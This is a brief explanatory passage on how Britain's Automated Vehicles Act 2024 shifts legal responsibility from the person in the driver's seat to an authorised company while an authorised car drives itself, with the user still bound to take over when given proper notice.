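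Lawmakers can also release people from responsibility for systems they do not really control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, and an authorised company answers to the regulator instead. The person still has duties, such as taking over when the car gives proper notice. This protection does not cover partial driving automation.
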